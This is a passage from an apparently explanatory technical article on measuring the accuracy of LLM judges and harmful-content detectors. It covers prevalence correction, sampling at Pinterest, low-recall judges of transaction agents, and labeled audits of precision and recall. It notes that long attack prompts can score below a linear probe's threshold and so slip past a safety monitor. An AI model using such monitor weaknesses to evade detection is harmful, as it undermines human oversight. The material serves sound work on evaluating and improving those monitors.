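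Ordinary long prompts would be enough to reset that second probe's threshold and bring the 82% down, but they would not show how many attacks still score above the new threshold. Kramár and colleagues solved the problem by changing how the probe combines tokens. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

### Correcting a judge's count

When a judge's flags are used to estimate how common something is, the correction for a flagged share applies directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If it accepts half of a large test set, the corrected estimate is that 33% of the answers are correct. If the two acceptance rates were estimated from 100 human-labeled answers of each kind, the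 paper's formula gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 43%.

Lee and colleagues show that this estimate, unlike several alternatives, stays unbiased when the labeled and new answers come from different distributions. This holds only under label shift, so the correction fails if the judge is less accurate on the new answers.

When positives are rare, a language model judge's false positives can greatly inflate the estimate of how common they are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Every day, the system samples posts, favoring those with many views and high risk scores. A language model labels them, and the system weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If 0.1% of views are violations,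 a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.1% would give an estimate of 0.19%, almost double the true share.

Dobi and colleagues therefore first write prompts that minimize false positives, then apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported prevalence. They estimate the judge's error rates on a subsample from the same daily draw, because estimates from a convenient set of labeled examples can be wrong. This takes many labels. Even with 10,000 labeled negatives and a known recall, the corrected prevalence has a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points. That is about a third of the prevalence if the prevalence is 0.1%, but more than three times the prevalence if it is 0.01%.

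A judge with low recall causes a different failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of AI agents that handle transactions, with a recall of about 0.2. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the prevalence from zero flags. Where it flags one case in ten, the true prevalence could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the error rates assumed.

### Which requirements need a labeled audit?

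In the alert example, the detector flags 0.108% of a million conversations. If we know that at most one in 10,000 is harmful, the earlier bound puts the false positive rate between 0.098% and 0.108%. Unlabeled traffic is therefore enough to reset the threshold to meet a limit on the number of alerts, or a limit on false positives if positives are rare compared with the flagged share.

A precision requirement needs labels only on alerts. Reviewing 300 random ones would estimate the 7% precision with a standard error of 1.5 points.

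A recall requirement takes far more work to check. The 20 missed positives are among 998,920 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer sampling at random would read about 50,000 conversations on average to find one. Sampling by score would help little if the missed positives scored as low as the linear probe's long attacks.

A second detector that works differently can show that the first detector's recall is too low. Suppose the first detector found 80 harmful conversations in a day, and reviewers find 15 more among those that only the second detector flagged. The first detector's recall that day was then at most 80 / 95, or about 0.84. This audit cannot show that recall is high enough, because it doesn't find positives that both detectors miss.
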